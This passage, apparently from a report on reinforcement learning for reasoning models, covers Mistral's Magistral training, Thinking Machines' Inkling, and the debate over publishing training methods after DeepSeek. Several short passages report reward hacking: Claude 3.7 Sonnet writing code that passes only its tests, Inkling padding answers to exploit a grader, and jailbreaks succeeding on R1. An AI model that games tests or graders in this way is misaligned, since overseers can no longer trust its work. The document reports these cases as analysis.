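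Mistral gave an answer with the wrong format 0 without checking it further. R1-Zero could still earn half its reward for a correct answer without the markers. Mistral also subtracted up to 0.1 as an answer approached the length limit, a penalty it took from DAPO. It translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages to teach the model to reason in the user's language. On translated versions of AIME 2024, the finished model scored between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish), compared with 73.6% in English.

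### How Mistral chose its questions

Mistral began with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000. It first removed proofs, incomplete questions and answers that a program could not check, which left 501,000. The remaining cuts concerned difficulty:

1. An older model, Mistral Large 2, answered each problem 16 times. Mistral discarded problems that it never solved or solved too easily.
2. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest with reinforcement learning.
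3. The newly trained model answered the whole original set 16 times, and Mistral again removed the easiest and the unsolved problems.
4. If most of the new model's answers agreed with one another but not with the reference, Mistral assumed that the reference was wrong and dropped the problem.

The second round of answers let Mistral keep many hard problems that it would have discarded as impossible based on the older model's answers. The last rule probably removed a few good problems on which the model made the same mistake every time, but a wrong answer key does more harm because it penalizes correct reasoning. Mistral also collected 35,000 programming problems with tests.

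### Training without waiting

The longest answers in a batch can take five times as long to generate as the shortest, and waiting for them leaves many GPUs idle, so Mistral let its generating GPUs run continuously. The trainer sent them new weights whenever the policy changed, even in the middle of an answer, so one answer could contain text from several versions of the policy.

Like DeepSeek in *DeepSeekMath*, Mistral took one step per batch, but its answers were slightly out of date by the time it took that step. The probability ratios therefore differed from 1, and clipping could take effect, which it never did in *DeepSeekMath*.

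In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and batches of 8,192 answers, Mistral found that performance fell when it split a batch into more than two parts and took a training step on each. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with batches of the same size but split them into 16. DeepSeek generated answers differently, and for R1 it used a much looser clip ratio, so each lab's choice may be right for its own system.

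### What reinforcement learning alone achieved

| Benchmark | Mistral Medium 3 (start) | Magistral Medium | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single try | 26.8% | 73.6% | 77.9% (71.0% in January 2025) |
| AIME 2024, majority vote | 43.4% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.6% | 70.8% | 75.8% (73.3% in January 2025) |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

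Magistral Medium gained almost 47 percentage points on AIME 2024. Mistral compared it with DeepSeek's model using DeepSeek's January figures, which made the two models look closer in mathematics than the figures in the revised R1 paper do. Magistral did better in programming.

R1-Zero started from a base model, whereas Magistral started from Mistral Medium 3, which had already gone through conventional post-training and could follow instructions and hold a conversation. Magistral is therefore a test of reinforcement learning without reasoning examples, but not of reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning. It kept the earlier model's strengths, and its instruction-following score rose from 86.8% to 87.4%. R1-Zero was worse at following instructions than its base model.

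Mistral also disputes one of DeepSeek's conclusions. DeepSeek had found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned far more from R1's solutions than from its own reinforcement learning. Mistral ran a similar comparison on its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3. On AIME 2024, the model scored 65.4% after fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's solutions, 65.8% after reinforcement learning alone, and 70.7% after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, the combination Mistral used to make Magistral Small.

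Part of the disagreement may come from the teachers, since R1 was stronger than Magistral Medium. The students also differed, because Mistral's had already been trained to follow instructions. Still, the result counts against a general rule that small models need distillation. Majority-vote accuracy moved in the opposite direction from single-try accuracy. It was 90.0% (27 of 30 problems) after fine-tuning, 86.7% (26) after reinforcement learning and 83.3% (25) after both. The decline may be chance, but it fits Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent without widening the range of problems it can solve.

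In a side experiment, Mistral also fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on 1.3 million R1 solutions from Open-R1 and a similar project, then applied reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning added more than 12 points on AIME 2025 and brought the model level with R1 in mathematics and programming, though its GPQA score fell from 72.9% to 71.0%. Distilling from R1 would thus have given Mistral a stronger model than the Magistral Medium it released.

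Mistral tried rewarding programs for the fraction of tests they passed instead of rewarding only those that passed every test. Training was faster and discarded a third as much data, but the final LiveCodeBench score was two points lower, perhaps because wrong programs also received some reward. Meta, by contrast, got better results from its graded similarity score than from rewarding only exact matches. Exact matches with a developer's fix are so rare that an all-or-nothing reward would give most groups no signal.

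Jian Hu (2025), in *Best Practices in RL for Reasoning Capable LLMs*, judged that Mistral had combined proven techniques well without introducing a fundamentally new one. That is a fair description of the algorithm, but the filtering procedure and the generating system took more original work.

Mistral's later models moved back towards the R1 pipeline. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the company fine-tuned these smaller models first and then used GRPO in two stages. The first covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The second covered general requests, for which a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria and the reward was the fraction it met. Mistral also raised the length limit from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens because many answers were being cut off, and results improved, as they had for R1-Zero.

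### Inkling: a Chinese design and an unnamed algorithm

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released its first large model in July 2026. Press coverage focused on the model's Chinese sources. In *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Dong (董) cited the Financial Times for the claims that the model's architecture draws on DeepSeek-V3 and that its post-training used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

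Thinking Machines Lab's own announcement, *Inkling* (2026), confirms both claims but narrows them. Only the mixture-of-experts part "largely follows DeepSeek-V3". In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Inkling has 256 of these and uses six for each token, plus two shared experts that are always active. V3 also has 256 but uses eight for each token, plus one shared expert. Both models keep the experts evenly busy with an adjustable bias in the router, whereas older designs added a penalty to the training objective.

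Much of the rest of Inkling's design is different. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, highlighted its short convolutions, which mix information between neighbouring tokens, and its learned representation of the distance between tokens. He noted that the company had published no experiment isolating the convolutions' effect.

Thinking Machines says it used Kimi K2.5 and other open models to generate data for an initial round of fine-tuning, which took a small fraction of the post-training computation. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million rollouts, almost six times as many as R1-Zero. The fine-tuning may still have mattered, since Gandhi and colleagues' experiments suggest that a modest number of examples can give a model the habits that reinforcement learning later strengthens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card*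 (2026) repeats the expert counts but mentions DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models only in benchmark comparisons, not as sources of the design or the data. It describes the training data only as public, third-party or synthetic.

Neither document names the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train Inkling. The announcement calls the training large-scale and asynchronous, which could describe GRPO, PPO or many other methods. Inkling is documented as adopting DeepSeek's architecture and another Chinese company's data, but not as adopting GRPO. John Schulman, PPO's first author, joined Thinking Machines as chief scientist when the company launched in February 2025. The company has not described his part in Inkling's training, and his presence is not evidence that Inkling used PPO.

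The company is more open about its rewards. To teach the model to forecast, it used real questions whose outcomes were already known, with scoring rules that pay best for honest probabilities. The Brier score is one such rule. If $p$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the reward can be

$$1 - (p - o)^2$$

For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.79 on average and a forecast of 1 scores 0.70, so the model gains nothing by overstating its confidence. For open-ended questions, one grader compared the answer with a list of criteria. The company found that a model could exploit this grader by adding many facts in case some matched the list, so a second grader searched the web and penalized false claims.

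Inkling's reasoning became terser during training. Early on it wrote "We need to understand", and later "We need determine". Thinking Machines attributes this to efficiency, and it had penalized each token to teach the model different levels of effort. R1-Zero had no such penalty, and its reasoning kept getting longer.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (November 2026) describes "a large, unified RL run" and automated graders that judge how the model approached a programming task as well as whether its code passed the tests. DeepSeek had meanwhile moved in the opposite direction, training V4's specialists separately.

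### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Nobody outside these three companies can say whether they use GRPO for their leading models, because they don't publish their reinforcement learning algorithms. OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, but the weights don't show which algorithm produced them, and OpenAI said only that it had trained them with techniques similar to those behind o3.

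The companies have disclosed a little more about rewards. Google says it trained its Gemini 2.5 models with verifiable rewards and with judgments from other models. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that only worked for the tests it had to pass, and traced this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic must therefore have used tests, or something close to them, as a reward.

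Google's open Gemma 3 models, from March 2025, are the closest example of an acknowledged debt to DeepSeek. Google rewarded them for correct answers to mathematics problems and cited both the R1 paper and Tülu 3 for the practice, but instead of GRPO it used algorithms it had developed itself for learning from human feedback. Knowing that a frontier model learned from checkable answers is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm used to train it.

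## What the case implies for publishing or withholding training methods

People draw opposite conclusions from DeepSeek about whether to publish training methods. Some see R1 as proof that American researchers helped a competitor by publishing theirs, including some developed partly for safety. Others reply that OpenAI's secrecy about o1 did not stop DeepSeek, and that Western laboratories later learned from DeepSeek's papers. These arguments all depend on what would have happened if laboratories had published more or less, which the public record can only partly settle.

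### How much did RLHF research speed up AI?

RLHF began partly as safety research, and OpenAI published it with code and data. It also makes language models more useful to customers, so any company that can train such models benefits from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives RLHF as its example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", meaning that it improves a model's performance as well as its safety. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, considers a hypothetical rival that obtained RLHF before publication. The rival could have improved every model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a finished model.

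Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF had added little to companies' revenue so far, because imitation learning worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as its commercial value grew. He also argued that safety researchers needed a working basic method before they could study how it fails or build anything more ambitious. He expected that avoiding RLHF would only postpone some progress, because people would underestimate their models for a while and then catch up abruptly. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

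Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited ChatGPT with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano first found the $10 billion implausible, but accepted it once Habryka explained that he meant a 2% to 5% increase in a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. They still disagreed about how much the ChatGPT release had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka closer to eight to sixteen. If RLHF accounts for half of that, Habryka's estimate for RLHF is four to eight weeks.

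These are guesses, and the evidence behind them is thin. OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated answers and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons showing only modest gains, but the two models may also have differed in other ways. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile replies made it a much worse product than ChatGPT. He relied on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and other commenters blamed poor training data. The InstructGPT experiment is better evidence than either. Labelers clearly preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained only by imitation, so "nearly as well" understates how much RLHF helps.

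Another commenter argued to Christiano that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved nothing by working on it, and if not, they did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually, so the benefits of an earlier start have to be weighed against the harms. This is a fair reply, but the earlier start also gave companies such as DeepSeek the method sooner.

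### What DeepSeek gained from RLHF

R1 is a weak example of the harm that critics of RLHF research have in mind, because its reasoning came from rule-based rewards and owes little to human feedback. DeepSeek used preference rewards only briefly, at the end of R1's training. The KL penalty came from RLHF research, but it was not essential.

RLHF probably helped DeepSeek more indirectly. By 2022 OpenAI had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a very large language model without ruining it, and DeepSeek designed GRPO for the same arrangement of policy, reward model and reference model. Without OpenAI's papers, DeepSeek could still have built on REINFORCE, Kool and colleagues' group baseline and STaR, but it would probably have needed more time, though nobody can say how much.

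Keeping RLHF from DeepSeek would also have required many years of secrecy. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, six years after the first RLHF paper, and by then researchers who knew the method had moved between several companies. Helen Toner, who heads a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that an algorithmic secret may fit into a single sentence and that people who change jobs often take such secrets with them.

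### Did secrecy protect o1?

While OpenAI was developing o1, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Dataconomy's *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (2025). DeepSeek nevertheless released a comparable open model about four months after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had predicted in 2024 that secrecy would not stop others from catching up with OpenAI.

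However, OpenAI's announcement had already revealed the general approach. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish ideas that outsiders can easily notice, such as reasoning models, from subtle training tricks that leave no visible trace. A company can hardly sell a new kind of model while hiding that such a model is possible. The o1 case is therefore weak evidence of how well a company can protect the less visible details of its training. Known cases also make secrecy look less effective than it is, because secrets that nobody has rediscovered don't appear in the public record.

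Four months is also how long it took a company that already had GRPO and was developing a strong base model. A less prepared group would have needed longer, and this difference matters for deciding whom secrecy holds back. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to calculate it. The paper is about releasing model weights, but the same reasoning can be applied to methods. Suppose a group without access finds a substitute at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, so that its average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. If the full value of access is $q$, then the expected gain from an immediate release, measured $t$ years later, is

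$$q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

A group that would need four months on average to find the method on its own has $\lambda = 3$. After a year, publication has added only 5% of the full value, because the group would almost certainly have found the method anyway. For a group with $\lambda = 0.7$, which would need about 17 months on average, publication has added 50%. Secrecy would then delay a company like DeepSeek only a little, and a university laboratory much more.

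The numbers are illustrative, since four months is a single observation and 0.7 is Commey's assumption about the defenders in the model. The result also doesn't show that release is better overall. Groups with no other route to the technology gain the most from a release, and some of them may want to misuse it. Misuse is a more serious worry for a finished model that anyone can run than for a training method that requires a large base model and many GPUs.

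### Amodei's case for controlling chips

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei explained DeepSeek's success differently in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He considered V3 the real innovation and wrote that R1 "essentially replicates" o1. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could briefly produce a good reasoning model. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

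Amodei also thought people had exaggerated how cheaply DeepSeek worked. By his account, V3 nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual decline of about a factor of four per year. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth roughly $1 billion. Amodei concluded that the number of chips would decide the competition, and that American controls on exporting them to China had become more important. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball agreed that R1 did not invalidate the controls, but thought it exposed weaknesses in American AI policy.

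DeepSeek's later figures support part of this account, since R1's post-training cost little compared with training the base model. But the crossover lasted longer than Amodei expected. Later in 2025, NVIDIA and AI2 produced strong reasoning models with reinforcement learning runs roughly the size of DeepSeek's. His forecast may hold better for the most expensive models, whose makers don't publish what they spend.

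Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check what Anthropic already knew. His essay does not mention R1-Zero, arguably the most original part of DeepSeek's work. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asked whether R1-Zero had been obvious to the big laboratories or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down.

Publishing methods could do harm even if chips matter most. Amodei describes an efficiency idea as a "compute multiplier". Suppose an American laboratory has ten times as much computing power as a Chinese one and finds a way to double training efficiency. If it publishes the idea, both laboratories benefit and its lead stays at ten to one. If it keeps the idea secret, its effective lead becomes twenty to one until the other laboratory finds the same idea or an equally good one. Export controls make such ideas more valuable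 to a Chinese company that can't simply buy more chips. Amodei does not call for secrecy about methods in his essay, though, and he predicts that American laboratories will use any of DeepSeek's efficiency ideas they had not already discovered.

### What policy analysts infer from DeepSeek

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek to show that stolen or leaked algorithms could help a country make up for a shortage of chips. They note that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with about a tenth of the compute and budget of leading American models. They add in a footnote that the published cost excludes earlier experiments, and that analysts put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. They also attribute DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, but the distillation DeepSeek has documented used its own R1 as the teacher, so it can't explain how R1 learned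 to reason. DeepSeek may show that good algorithms save compute, but as far as the public record shows, its algorithms were either published or its own.

A study from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, emphasizes talent instead. It traced the education and careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and attributes the company's breakthroughs to changes in where AI researchers train and work. The study can show who did the work, but not whether equally able people could have done it with fewer chips or without published methods.

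Other writers focus on distillation, in which a laboratory trains its model on another model's outputs. An article on the law and policy site Just Security calls for sanctions because Chinese laboratories extract abilities from American models without bearing the cost of developing them. Such sanctions have no bearing on whether OpenAI should have published PPO. Toner thinks distillation helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and she warns against basing policy on the assumption that their progress depends only on theft.

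DeepSeek could draw on capable researchers, thousands of chips, a large published literature and possibly some outputs copied from other models. A single success can't show which of these DeepSeek needed.

### Who benefited from DeepSeek's openness?

The case for publication is strongest among developers of open models, several of whom have documented what they took from DeepSeek. DeepSeek also drew on other researchers' work. In *The Manhattan Project Was Secret. Should America's AI Work Be Too?* (Mims, 2025), the AI2 researcher Tim Dettmers describes finding his 2021 work on training with less powerful hardware among DeepSeek's citations. He was most pleased that DeepSeek had explained how it used the work, so that he and others could improve on it.

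The investor Anjney Midha makes a broader argument for openness in the same article. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-3. Publication helped the field, but the example is less encouraging for publishers, because Google's competitor built the product that made the technology famous. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, takes the opposite view and compares open AI development to sharing the details of the Manhattan Project.

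Closed laboratories could read DeepSeek's papers without publishing anything in return. OpenAI had kept o1's method secret and still got a detailed description of R1. The benefits of DeepSeek's openness therefore give governments and funders a reason to want more publication, but give a company little reason to publish its own methods. OpenAI's behaviour fits this. Days after R1's release, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but that changing this was not its highest priority. Dataconomy reported that the company then tightened secrecy among its own staff. That August, OpenAI released open-weight models without their training method.

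Closed companies' losses are harder to document. In Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025), William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, questioned the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic and expected Cohere and Mistral to suffer most. But Mistral became one of the companies that most clearly benefited from DeepSeek's methods.

Competition from free models may also have forced prices down. The Information reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had cut the prices of their flagship models by more than 90% compared with earlier years, but that the cost of buying AI was slowly rising. Much of the fall in prices came before R1. According to Amodei, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, cost about a tenth as much to use as the original GPT-4.

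Nobody can weigh the gains against the losses precisely, because they fall on different companies and the closed ones disclose neither. The two groups are also hard to separate. Thomas Sohmers, who co-founded the chip company Positron, told Mims that DeepSeek's published techniques might lead to more proprietary models, since companies could now train specialized ones cheaply on their own data. The available evidence shows gains for open developers, while any lasting loss to closed ones is speculative.

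### Methods and safety findings

The case for publishing depends on the kind of research. PPO is a general algorithm, so withholding it would have deprived researchers in many fields of a useful tool. Doing so would probably have delayed DeepSeek only a little, since R1's training hardly relied on PPO's clipping. RLHF is a harder case because it made language models more useful as products but also gave safety researchers a method to study and improve.

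Research on how training fails can also help developers improve capabilities. The over-optimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured is a central problem in AI safety, and DeepSeek cited their work among its reasons for avoiding process reward models. But withholding the finding would have achieved little, because DeepSeek ran into reward hacking in its own experiments. Developers unaware of the problem might also release worse-behaved models.

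Other safety information is almost useless to a competitor. Toner lists the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and the extent to which AI is automating its research. She argues that companies should not use trade secrets as an excuse for withholding this information, because it overlaps very little with the designs, training recipes and datasets that rivals want. For example, DeepSeek reports in its own paper that jailbreaks usually worked on R1 when it ran without an external filter. That finding matters to anyone who deploys the model, but it doesn't help anyone train a stronger one.

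Other test results are sensitive because they could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Toner suggests giving these directly to the government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes several levels of disclosure that separate the evidence for a claim from the details that would pass on a dangerous ability. At one level, researchers publish their results but remove sensitive prompts, model weights or descriptions of attacks. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar distinction for cooperation between rival countries. They consider it less risky for countries to work together on shared safety protocols and ways to verify claims about AI systems than to run joint evaluations or share computing infrastructure.

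Publication also informs governments, but only if officials read the papers. Tim Fist, a policy researcher at the Institute for Progress, told a House committee in April 2025 that DeepSeek's impact had surprised Washington even though its research was public and its dependence on American chips was known.
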